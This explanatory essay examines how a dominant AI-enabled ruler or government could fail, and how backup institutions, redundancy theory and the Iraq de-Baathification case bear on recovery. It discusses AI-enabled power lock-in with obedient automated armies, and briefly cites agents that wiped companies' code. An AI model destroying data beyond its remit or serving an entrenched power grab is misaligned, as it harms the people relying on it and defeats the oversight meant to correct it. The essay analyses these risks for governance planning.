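Even perfectly obedient AI systems need a designated person to obey, and autocrats usually avoid naming an heir because an heir can gather supporters and take over early. This risk was borne out in Kazakhstan, where Nursultan Nazarbayev stepped down as president in 2019 after 29 years, handed the office to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and kept real influence as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that job and arrested his allies.

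An AI-enabled ruler would face the same problem more acutely. Tokayev needed the Kazakh elite to change sides, and they had time to see who was likely to win. If the army and the tax system obey whoever holds certain credentials, giving those credentials to an heir hands over control of both at once. If the ruler keeps them to himself, his sudden death may leave nobody able to give a valid order. If several people hold them, they could quarrel and give the same machines opposite orders.

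A ruler could try to lock in his rule by having the AI obey his wishes after he dies and ignore everyone else. That would end the fight over access to the AI, but either people or the AI would still have to decide what his wishes imply in situations he never imagined. People could quarrel over the answer, while an AI left to decide could make mistakes that nobody could correct.

### What the ruler doesn't know

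*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make dictators worse informed. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that the paper was a response to the claim that surveillance data and machine learning would give authoritarian states an edge over democracies. Officials whose careers depend on the figures falsify them, and frightened citizens keep quiet, so the models learn from bad data. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but critics there can expose the bias.

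The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. Decades of censorship had taught people not to write the things the model needed to learn from. Training it on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved its accuracy significantly. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang's paper, calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

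Anastasopoulos and Lian add that better models can't fix the problem of false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will flag about ten real threats and 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand alerts is correct. The police can either pursue every alert and anger innocent people, or ignore the alerts and miss the real threats. China's COVID "health codes", which decided who could travel, had similar problems. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Public anger at controls like these helped cause the nationwide protests that November.

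An AI-enabled ruler might do better than this. AI officials have no careers to protect, so they would have less reason to falsify figures. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose, so he picks loyal advisers over competent ones and makes worse decisions. AI advisers could be both loyal and competent, so the ruler would not have to choose between the two. Citizens would still hide their opinions, though, and advisers trained never to oppose the ruler might be poor at telling him he is wrong.

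Bad information doesn't always bring a ruler down. The Communist Party has governed China since 1949 despite some disastrous misjudgements. Recovery may depend more on the damage done while a ruler stays in power than on whether he falls.

### Attacks, shortages and accidents

A government that replaces soldiers with software can lose its army to hackers without a battle. 80,000 Hours notes that a country with a strong lead in hacking could break into many military AI systems at once and either disable them or use them itself. This would be easier if the systems were identical copies, since they would all share the same weaknesses.

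AI systems also need electricity and a steady supply of new chips. A long power cut in an automated state could stop the police and the benefits office at the same time, whereas soldiers in a conventional dictatorship could still carry out their orders. Rivals that make chip components could cause similar disruption more slowly by withholding them. Forethought points out that a coalition containing the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to pressure, so this weakness shrinks as dominance grows.

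Accidents can happen without an enemy. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however many safety devices people add. This is likely when a system's parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one step triggers the next with little time or spare capacity to catch an error.

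A government run by AI agents could easily have both. Suppose a tax system wrongly marks a food distributor as bankrupt. The payments system freezes the distributor's accounts and the fuel system cancels its deliveries, as they were designed to do, and the shops it supplies are empty before anyone has looked at the original error.

Jackson cites small incidents, including agents that wiped companies' code, and concludes that people should expect "normal AI accidents". This is a reasonable inference from Perrow's theory, but the theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen or how bad they will be. Jackson addresses this uncertainty by describing four hypothetical futures, in which the harm from AI incidents ranges from small to far greater than AI's benefits.

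His main point is that whoever wins the race to advanced AI could still lose afterwards. Say that AI brings benefits B a year and incidents cost the winner C a year. A runner-up starts T years later but manages risk slightly better, with costs of 0.95C. If nothing else changes, the runner-up's total gains overtake the winner's after

t = T × (B − 0.95C) / 0.05C

years, counted from the winner's start. With invented numbers, if B is 100, C is 95 and the delay is five years, the runner-up moves ahead after just over ten years. If C is only 20, it takes about 400 years. Careful management decides the contest only when accidents cost nearly as much as AI brings in, or more.

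This is reassuring for the world as a whole because, if the winner's systems do badly, the runner-up country has a working alternative and has learned from the mistakes. A globally dominant actor would have no runner-up, and the harm from its accidents would keep accumulating. Jackson also warns that in the worst futures the damage spreads across borders, so even countries that stayed out of the race would need protection from it.

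### Secure and still failing

The two cases are mostly compatible. The lock-in argument is mainly about whether anyone could remove the actor, while most of the ways the actor could fail concern whether it does its job. The cases conflict over loyalty and succession, where the lock-in argument depends on alignment working almost perfectly and the sceptics expect that it won't.

Security could also make failures worse. Protests make a ruler nervous, but he also learns from them that something is wrong. Yang's model improved when it had access to posts from people outside the censors' reach, and Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments secretly depend on freer countries for accurate information. An actor that dominated the whole world would have nowhere to get that information, and no neighbour to send engineers or grain when its systems broke.

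How long the actor lasts matters as well. If it has a constant chance p of a serious failure each year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If an actor has a constant 0.5% chance of failing each year, its chance of failing is 39% over a century and over 99% over a thousand years. On this assumption, even a very durable actor is almost certain to fail eventually.

The best reply is that p might not stay constant. A regime that learns from each mistake and copies the lesson to every machine might keep getting safer. If p started at 0.5% and halved every ten years, the total chance of the regime ever failing would be only about 10%. Learning would work well against repeated faults but less well in new situations, and a world government has no predecessors to learn from. The lock-in literature makes a persuasive case that a regime's goals could stay fixed for a very long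 time, but it gives much less reason to think that its performance would stay steady.

### When planning for recovery matters

Planning matters most where the actor is dominant but something still limits it. Examples include a company that runs a country's payments under a government that can regulate it, and an elected government whose courts still work. These actors can stop operating, split up or lose access to their suppliers, and others still have enough power to prepare for that. Planning also matters more when the actor relies on one model or one chip supplier, and when people couldn't go without the service for long.

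Whether a dominant actor would ever fail matters least in practice under a ruler who has loyal automated forces and regards any alternative as a threat. He would close backup institutions even though the need for them would be great. Autocrats who won't name an heir are also unlikely to fund a backup such as a second treasury.

Even so, rulers do allow institutions that solve a problem for them. Farrell mentions that authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls for officials only, because they want to know what people think without the public knowing it too. A ruler worried about hackers might accept paper records, hand-operated water pumps or a second AI system from another developer, since none of these could easily replace him. But people would have to establish backups with their own legal authority before he was strong enough to refuse, or keep them abroad.

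Forethought suggests that if several governments build AGI together, they should make the arrangement temporary and agree at the start to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once did. A fixed date would give each government an occasion to ask for its own records, staff and systems, but it would help little if one member could already ignore the others by then.

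## How much protection does a second institution give?

Separate records, staff and systems require a government to pay for the same work twice, which public administrators have usually regarded as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau disagreed in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He described an airline pilot who landed safely despite a faulty rudder because other features of the aircraft let him compensate. Landau thought this kind of overlap made airliners both reliable and able to adapt.

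Government reformers wanted an organisation whose parts fit together exactly, with nothing to spare. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about buying weapons, explains why this is hard to achieve. If a process has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole process works only 36.6% of the time, so every step has to be almost perfect. Landau's alternative came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who proved that enough spares can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. Perfect reliability is still out of reach. Sah (1991) points out that a similar theorem relies on infinitely many parts, which to an economist means infinite cost. But the first few spares can be very good value, because each adds the same cost and divides the chance of failure.

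A second institution can also reveal mistakes that a monopoly would never notice. The US Defense Department was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch. According to Acquisition Talk, nobody would have known that a launch could cost under $100 million if SpaceX had not built a competing rocket. This benefit matters when the dominant actor stays in charge but does its job badly, because a small office doing the same work gives people something to compare it with.

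### Evidence from buses and trains

Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, tested these ideas on American city transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rail district ran overlapping services. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while mechanical faults and labour disputes disrupted the trains. The agencies were almost completely independent, so trouble at one did not spread to the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone.

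Washington, D.C. had put its buses and trains under one organisation. It was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a cautious design. But the merger hurt the ageing bus system, which senior managers neglected for several years because they saw finishing the railway as their main job. Cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year, but Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money.

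In Minneapolis-St Paul, two regional agencies proposed rival transit plans. The contest gave the state legislature real options, and the final design was one neither agency had imagined at the start. The contest also became unpleasantly personal, and Bendor suggested formal rules for such contests.

Three case studies can't settle a general question, and the stakes were low, since many people could drive when the buses stopped. Still, the Washington case is a useful warning that a careful monopoly can run well for years but has little reason to maintain its backup once it owns it.

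### Independent and shared failures

Bendor's own illustration of the basic result, which Farnam Street quotes, is a car with two separate brake circuits. The same reasoning applies to two pension offices. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being unable to pay in a given year, and trouble at one makes trouble at the other no more likely. The main office fails in 10 years out of 100. The backup fails in a tenth of those years, so both fail in 1 year out of 100. In general, if each of n independent institutions fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is

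p × p × … × p = p^n

A third office would reduce the chance to 0.1%, and a fourth to 0.01%.

Real institutions are rarely independent. One power cut, strike or faulty software update can stop two offices at once. Engineers handle this by splitting each institution's failures into two groups. A share β (beta) comes from causes that hit both institutions, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that hit only one. The chance of a shared failure is βp. The chance that both fail separately in the same year is (1 − β)p multiplied by itself. Adding the two gives the approximate chance that both fail:

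βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this is 0.02 + 0.08², or 2.64%. The last column of the table shows this result divided by p, which is the chance that the backup is also down when the main office fails.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both fail | Chance that the backup is down when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.64% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 53% |

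If half of all failures have a common cause, a backup that looks 90% reliable on its own will fail more than half the times people need it. Adding more offices of the same kind hardly helps. If a fifth of failures have a common cause (β = 0.2), a third office reduces the chance of total failure only from 2.64% to 2.05%, and adding more can't reduce it below 2%.

Shared causes matter even more when the institutions are reliable. If each office fails only 1% of the time and β is still 0.2, both fail at once about 0.2% of the time, 20 times as often as independent offices would. A country with two very reliable tax agencies would therefore gain more from making them different than from improving either one.

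Jones (2025), a NASA engineer, says in the conference presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little. His figure comes from engineering. The proportion is probably higher for two government offices, though this is a guess, because they may share a budget, a legal system, a payroll provider and a minister. Two offices running copies of one AI model would also share its mistakes.

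Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, putting the units in different places, and avoiding shared control or power. *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) similarly distinguishes between two kinds of backup in armed forces: identical spares, such as parallel communication lines, and different systems that can each do the whole job, such as the American nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Any one of the three could have inflicted massive damage on the Soviet Union.

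A country can also handle a wider range of problems if its institutions differ. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. One of its four conditions for control is requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. That capacity includes speed and reach as well as force. Suppose an automated pension service can cope with a surge in claims but not with a long power cut. An identical service in another city on the same grid adds no variety. A few hundred post offices with printed lists and cash could deal with the power cut, even though they could not handle the surge.

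### Recovery time

A low failure rate is only half of what people want from an institution. They also want it back quickly. Engineers combine the two in availability, the share of time for which something works:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose a dominant actor runs for 50 years on average before it fails. If recovery takes 20 years, its functions are available 71% of the time (50/70). If recovery takes 2 years, they are available 96% of the time (50/52). To reach 96% with a 20-year recovery, the actor would have to run for 500 years between failures. So in this example, cutting recovery from 20 years to 2 improves availability as much as making the actor last ten times longer. Faster recovery may well be easier to achieve, because a country can practise it but can't test in advance whether an actor will last 500 years.

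Repairing the main institution quickly also makes the backup more dependable, because the backup is needed for less time. If the backup has a constant risk of failure and lasts 50 years on average, its chance of failing while the main institution is down is about 4% if repair takes 2 years and 33% if it takes 20.

Availability is an average, so it treats one outage of 20 years the same as ten outages of 2 years each. But in 20 years most of the people who knew how to run the old system would retire, so the recovery might never finish. Even a short outage can be too long for some services. A city can't go without water for even a week, however high the long-run average. For such services, the target should be a limit on the length of any single outage, based on how long people can survive without the service.

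### Who has to agree before anyone acts?

Pension offices mainly fail by not acting. Institutions can also act when they shouldn't, and a second institution can make that more likely. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. Launching an unsafe shuttle is a wrongful action, and grounding a safe one is wrongful blocking.

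Sah and Stiglitz argue in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that how these errors add up depends on how an organisation combines its decisions. They compare hierarchies with "polyarchies", in which any one of several people can approve a project. Suppose each reviewer makes the wrong call 10% of the time, independently of the others. If two reviewers must both approve a launch, an unsafe one goes ahead only when both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. But they block a safe launch if either is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the time. If either reviewer can approve the launch alone, an unsafe launch goes ahead 19% of the time and a safe one is blocked 1% of the time.

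| Rule | Wrongful action | Wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The two-of-three rule does well on both measures but needs a third reviewer. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) also weighs the gains from more thorough evaluation against its cost.

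Whether one institution should be able to act alone depends on whether a wrong action or a failure to act would do more harm. If two offices can each pay pensions, some people may be paid twice, but the offices can recover the extra money later. That is much better than nobody being paid. By contrast, requiring two approvals seems sensible for orders to use force or cut off a region's electricity, even though it will sometimes stop a justified order.

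The hardest decision is when a backup should take over. If the main actor has to agree that it has failed, it can veto its own replacement. If the backup can decide alone, it may replace a working government, which would amount to a coup. Requiring a vote of two out of three other bodies, perhaps a court, a parliament and an auditor, avoids both problems, but only if their errors are independent. If all three relied on the same AI adviser for the facts, they would tend to be wrong together, and the error rate would rise from 2.8% towards the 10% of a single reviewer.

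### Agencies that leave the work to each other

Unlike duplicate brake circuits, agencies know about each other and choose how hard to work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a game-theoretic model in which a politician decides how many agencies to give a task to, and the agencies may want a different result from hers. In this model, several agencies can do worse than one because each is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

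Ting's other results are more favorable to backups. Extra agencies can help the politician when the agencies don't share her aims, though they help less if even one agency has aims close to hers. She may not need them if she can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. Nobody can easily take the job away from a dominant AI-enabled actor, and its aims may differ from the public's. The model therefore offers some support for backing up a dominant actor, though it gives reasons against duplicating an ordinary office that answers to its minister.

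### When extra guards make a site less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the sites less safe. He gave three reasons. An extra component can bring down all the others, for example if a new guard is working for the attackers. Guards may also relax because they expect a colleague to respond. And people who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

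An extra component can add risk, as in this aircraft example with invented numbers. If each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of catching fire and destroying the plane, the chance of disaster with one engine is about 1%. With two engines, it is 0.03%, which combines a 0.01% chance that both stop and a 0.02% chance of a fire. A third engine almost eliminates the chance that all of them stop but raises the fire risk to 0.03%, so the total risk stays about the same. A fourth makes the plane less safe. Similarly, a second copy of a country's tax records gives thieves a second place to steal them from.

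In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's reasons by simulating a site that keeps hiring guards until security seems high enough. He assumed the managers' capacity to supervise the guards stayed the same. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target because more infiltrators got in, and the managers responded by hiring even more guards. Shirking wasted money and made the infiltration problem worse. Bolder behaviour alone did not make the system backfire, but it left the site more exposed to infiltration.

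*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply to Sagan, showed how much these results depend on assumptions about how quickly extra guards lower everyone's performance. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness. Bunn tried proportional cuts instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

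| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought a percentage cut was more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He also argued that guards might do better in larger groups. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight, could post guards in pairs, and could survive one traitor among twenty more easily than one among five. Neither he nor Sagan had data on which curve was right.

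A second institution helps in every column of the table. The disagreement is about the fourth and sixth institutions, and few countries are likely to have six tax agencies. Sagan's point about shared causes is harder to answer, since even a single backup can fail for the same reason as the institution it backs up. His point about risk-taking can work in both directions. Confidence in a backup helps leaders order a necessary shutdown, as Gruetzemacher argued, but it might also make them more careless about what they hand over to AI.

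### Complexity and cost

Safety engineers have a broader objection to redundancy. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They agree with Perrow, the theorist of normal accidents, that spare devices add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson would rather remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the connections between parts. They say air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few links between them.

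This is good advice about preventing accidents, and it applies to a dominant actor too. For example, a government could keep its tax system from freezing bank accounts automatically, so that one error can't spread. But the same paper notes that a ship needs lifeboats whatever might sink it. A backup institution serves a similar purpose, and it is least likely to cause trouble if it has few connections to the dominant actor.

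Overlap also costs money. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, linked overlapping Chinese agencies to higher compliance costs for contractors. Bureaucracies and their suppliers also favor duplication out of self-interest. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, which one general compared to a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken and Lepore treat the pair as an example of agencies expanding for their own benefit. Two such similar missiles would share many weaknesses, so taxpayers got little extra protection from paying for both.

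Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) suggests a compromise in which the US Congress would encourage overlap when committees design programmes but discourage it when agencies carry them out. That would keep the benefit of competing ideas and avoid much of the cost. It wouldn't help with recovery, though, because a rival plan doesn't provide a second agency that can pay pensions. Giving a backup agency a small part of the real work, perhaps one region's pensions, would cost more than Doran's compromise but much less than a full duplicate.

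### Many authorities under common rules

Elinor Ostrom's work, which Rost used for his test of institutional resilience, gives some evidence on how overlapping authorities perform. Ostrom and her colleagues studied American police in the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge the many small forces around big cities. They found that large centralised departments did no better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, although size helped with specialised work such as crime laboratories. Ostrom used the word "polycentric" for systems with many independent centres of decision-making.

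A polycentric system needs common rules as well as many centres. Overlapping police forces have to know whose case it is, when to help a neighbour and which court settles a dispute. Without such rules, two pension offices would send out conflicting letters, and rival armed forces could do far more harm. Her police studies measured everyday service, so they provide little evidence of how such a system copes with a collapse. Every centre also depends on the common rules, so a dominant actor that controlled the courts interpreting them could disable all the other centres together, which means a high β in the earlier formula.

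### Five tests of a real backup

A backup has to be separate, staffed, funded, authorised and exercised, and officials can check all five requirements before anything goes wrong. If each requirement holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the backup works only 59% of the time. It would still be well worth having. If the main actor fails 10% of the time and the two share no causes of failure, this backup cuts the chance of losing the service from 10% to about 4%.

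To check that a backup is separate, officials could ask what it would lose if the main actor's systems shut down tonight. Each thing it would lose, such as its AI model, its electricity, its payroll or its only readable copy of the records, raises β.

A staffed backup has specific people who could start work within days, though some of them can do other jobs until they are needed. *Centralized Management in Democratic Governance* (Stoller, 2023) found that Missouri's state government moved employees and resources between departments to fill gaps during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that this was integral to how it coped. Borrowing staff is cheaper than employing spares, but it works only while other departments have people to lend, so it would fail in a government that had automated all its departments.

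The backup's funding can be measured by how many months it could pay its wages and most urgent bills from an account that the main actor can't freeze. A promise of emergency money from the treasury doesn't count if the treasury is part of what failed.

For an authorised backup, a law already sets out who decides when it takes over, what it may do and when it must hand the work back. That law can't depend on the failing actor's signature. Banks, local officials and the public also need to know about the backup in advance, or they may reasonably treat its first instruction as fraud.

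The last requirement, exercise, tests whether the others are met. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks using equipment like laser tag. Bunn reports that these have been very valuable for finding weaknesses, although the guards know when a test is happening and so are unlikely to shirk. He wants people independent of the guard force to design the tests, because guards are unlikely to look hard for their own failings. A backup pension office could go beyond mock exercises by making the country's real payments for one day a year with the main system disconnected. That would show how often the backup fails and would probably reveal a few shared dependencies that nobody had listed.

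## Why did Iraq and Libya lack working institutions after their rulers fell?

Neither Iraq nor Libya had a backup that would have passed these five tests when its ruler fell. An American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003, and Libyan rebels with NATO air support drove Muammar Gaddafi from his capital in August 2011. Years of disorder followed in both countries. Iraq's large state broke down within weeks, while many of the people who had run it waited at home for instructions. Libya had a central bank and an oil company, but few other institutions that could work without Gaddafi.

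### Iraq before the invasion

In Saddam's Iraq, people had to join the Ba'ath Party to reach senior posts in the army, the government or the professions, according to *De-Ba'athification*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war. British defence intelligence put membership at 600,000 to 700,000 in early 2002, while American accounts put it at about two million. Membership was poor evidence of what someone believed or had done. Samir Sumaida'ie, who later became interior minister, said many ordinary people had joined to survive.

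Iraq's ministries ran the country from Baghdad through directors general, who controlled spending in each province. *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), likens this system to a giant octopus. The system left the provinces with few powers of their own, so they could do little once Baghdad stopped sending money and orders.

War and sanctions had worn down the Iraqi state. Iraq fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, lost the Gulf War in 1991 and was under UN sanctions until 2003. Corrupt officials had been selling off ministry property for years. When American marines captured the Rumaila oil complex, they thought someone had sabotaged the machinery, but the workers said it was always in that condition.

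Even so, the state could still do difficult things. The Trade Ministry kept a list of every household entitled to food rations, and ministers had made plans to repair war damage once the fighting stopped, as they had done in 1991. American planners were counting on the ministries to keep running, the Iraqi army to help keep order and oil revenue to pay for most of the rebuilding.

### The looting of the ministries

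Looting spread through Baghdad as American troops arrived in early April 2003, and it went on for several weeks. About 25,000 soldiers held a city of six million. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, refused to order them to shoot looters, who included women and children. Crowds carried off furniture and equipment, pulled wiring and pipes out of the walls, and set buildings on fire. The Health Ministry burned two or three times after American officials started to move back in. Looters and fires destroyed the buildings of 17 of the 20 ministries the Americans intended to restart.

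They also destroyed records. Clean-up crews removed six tons of scattered documents from the Health Ministry alone. A ministry can borrow another building, but without its files it may not know whom it employs or what it owes them.

Laith Kubba, an Iraqi exile who had advised the American planners, thought a radio announcement would have helped. Iraqis had lived through coups and knew to turn on the radio, where they expected someone to tell power and water workers to report for duty and everyone else to stay indoors, but for days no such announcement came. An announcement would have been an easy way to keep some services going, although workers might not have trusted a foreign army's promise of safe passage.

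SIGIR compares the country before the invasion with the weeks after it.

| | Before the invasion | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (megawatts) | 4,075 | 711 |
| Oil (million barrels a day) | 2.58 | 0.30 |
| Landline telephone subscribers | 833,000 | 0 |
| Soldiers and police | 1,300,000 | 7,000–9,000 |

The electricity figure dates from mid-April, a month before the Americans ordered any purges or dissolutions, so those orders can't explain it. Power surges had knocked out most of Baghdad's supply on 4 April. Looters and saboteurs then brought down nearly 1,000 pylons.

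Restarting Iraq's power system was difficult because power stations needed fuel oil, and refineries needed electricity to make it. *Rewiring a State*, a 2013 article from MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East, reports that Iraq almost ran out of petrol and cooking gas in mid-May 2003. The occupiers had to import fuel, and refineries kept shutting down that autumn for lack of reliable power, though the oil industry was basically intact. Power shortages thus caused failures in services that had looked separate.

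Guards saved some institutions from looting. American troops protected the Oil Ministry as soon as they entered Baghdad, and it reopened on 2 May, before any other ministry. A Shi'ite militia guarded 11 of the capital's 33 hospitals, and all 11 survived intact while looters stripped unguarded ones. In Basra, 30 engineers blocked the refinery gates with heavy equipment. Looting still did $943 million of damage across the oil industry, about twice as much as the war did.

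A few officials had also made copies. Bank managers personally protected the customer data of 170 branches. The director of computer services at the Trade Ministry kept the ration list at his home, and after the official copy vanished in the looting, his copy became the basis for registering voters in Iraq's first democratic election. That backup existed because one official had thought ahead, and nobody in Washington could have known about it.

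### The purge of the Ba'ath Party

In May 2003 the United States replaced its small reconstruction office in Baghdad with the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), an occupation government headed by Paul Bremer, a former ambassador. Jay Garner, the retired general who had run the office, had been meeting Iraqi politicians who planned to form an interim government within weeks. Bremer ended that effort on 16 May by taking all executive, legislative and judicial power.

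RAND's history of the occupation, *Occupying Iraq* (2009), casts doubt on whether the politicians were ready to govern, since the advisory council that Bremer later appointed couldn't agree on a chairman. But the decision not to put them in charge left Iraq without any Iraqi authority that could call officials back to work. American programmes also set up town councils that bypassed the directors general, so many towns had new leaders but no link to the ministries that had funded the towns.

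Bremer issued Order 1 the same day. It banned the top four ranks of the Ba'ath Party from public employment. It also removed any full party member from the top three layers of management in every ministry, state company, university and hospital. The CPA could grant exemptions.

Estimates of how many people lost their jobs differ by a factor of five. American intelligence expected about 20,000. *De-Baathification Statistics* (Cole, 2005) reproduces a translated newspaper interview in which Ali al-Lami, a member of the Iraqi commission that later ran the purge, gave a much higher upper limit.

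| Who made the estimate | People affected |
|---|---|
| American intelligence, for the order as planned | About 20,000 |
| RAND | About 30,000 |
| Garner and the CIA's Baghdad station chief | About 50,000 |
| Al-Lami, 2005 | At most 100,000, most of them entitled to return to lesser posts |

The figures probably differ partly because they count different groups. The low figure covers the people planners meant to remove. Al-Lami spoke after Iraqi politicians had controlled the process for two years, and he included people who could get their jobs back.

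His breakdown also bears on the dispute over whether the purge should have stopped at the third rank. He said that 80% of those affected were *firqa*, or division members, the fourth rank. If he was right, stopping at the third rank would have spared up to 80,000 people. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that a narrower purge of this kind could have done far less damage to Iraq's recovery.

Many teachers lost their jobs in de-Baathification. *Iraq's De-Baathification Still Haunts the Country, Holds Lessons for Others* (2013), a summary of research by the International Center for Transitional Justice, reports that the Education Ministry had dismissed 16,149 people by June 2004. The dismissals harmed schools so severely that the Coalition Provisional Authority ordered many of the dismissed staff reinstated.

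The purge had support among Iraqis. In a poll published in August 2003, 95% of respondents wanted all or some Ba'athists out of office, and Iraqi leaders mostly complained that the CPA was doing too little. Bremer handed the process to a commission led by Ahmad Chalabi, an exile politician, which promptly cancelled the exemptions that American officials had granted to fourth-rank members. Bremer later called the handover a mistake. RAND argues that an elected Iraqi government would probably have removed even more people to make room for its own supporters.

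That argument is persuasive about the number of dismissals, but it doesn't justify the method. ICTJ's *A Bitter Legacy* (2013), which draws on interviews with the commission's staff, identifies the central flaw as dismissing people for their rank instead of their conduct. ICTJ recommends vetting, in which officials examine each person's conduct and let them answer the charges. It also advises governments that lack accurate data to take more limited measures while they gather the facts. Iraq was clearly in that position in May 2003, because looters had burned many of the files needed for vetting. Temporarily suspending the most senior people and keeping everyone else at work until a review would have kept more of the state's knowledge available.

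### Had the army already dissolved itself?

A week later, on 23 May, Bremer's Order 2 dissolved the defence and information ministries, the army, navy and air force, the intelligence services and many smaller bodies, including the National Olympic Committee (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2003). It released all conscripts, cancelled every military rank and promised a termination payment of an unstated amount. Officers ranked colonel or above would get neither that payment nor a pension unless they could show that they had not been senior party members.

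SIGIR estimates that the order put about 500,000 men out of work, including about 300,000 conscripts. Bremer told Washington in June that it had put roughly 230,000 officers and non-commissioned officers out of work. The figures are roughly compatible if conscripts are left out, since most had not chosen the army as a career and many were probably glad to leave.

Defenders of the order say there was no army left to dissolve. John Abizaid, then deputy commander of American forces in the region, reported on 17 April that Iraq had no organised military units. Soldiers had gone home, as American leaflets had urged them to, and looters had stripped their barracks down to the bricks. Walter Slocombe, who drafted the order as Bremer's security adviser, argued that the Americans would have had to drag conscripts back from their homes. They would also have inherited about 11,000 officers at or near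 the rank of general, compared with about 300 generals in the American army. Kurdish and Shi'ite leaders opposed any revival of Saddam's forces.

Some American officers in Iraq thought the Iraqi soldiers were waiting for orders. Brigade commanders had contacted Iraqi officers and begun to re-form units. Paul Hughes, a colonel on Garner's staff, was in touch with Iraqi officers who had registered 137,000 former soldiers for a one-off payment. Ali Allawi, later defence minister, said Iraqis hated the police but widely respected the army, and that even Shi'ites found it hard to accept a country without an army.

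Both accounts can be true. The army's units, buildings and discipline had gone by mid-April, but many of its trained people were still at home, and someone could have found, paid and summoned them. Of the things a backup needs, Iraq still had skilled soldiers, lists of their names and considerable public acceptance. It lacked money and a legal authority to give them orders, and Order 2 formally removed both.

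The order can fairly be blamed for removing the quickest way to get an army back, but not for destroying one that was keeping Iraq safe, since no such army existed by then. RAND concludes that the CPA should have put soldiers on inactive status, kept paying them and recalled people selectively. That would have cost money, but the CPA ended up paying most of them anyway.

The delay in paying the former soldiers was probably the worst part. Bremer's staff took a month to announce regular payments and another month to start them. Meanwhile, former soldiers demonstrated in Baghdad and other cities. In Mosul, Iraqi police killed a protester, and 18 American soldiers were wounded in the riots that followed. Organised protests by former soldiers stopped once the CPA promised to pay, which suggests lost income was a large part of their grievance.

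Bremer kept the police, unlike the army, so the two can be compared. The police took even longer than the new army to become useful, and RAND says they were a serious source of insecurity for several years. RAND therefore blames the CPA mainly for failing to rebuild either force quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the police were less respected to begin with, but it shows that keeping an institution's legal status doesn't make it work.

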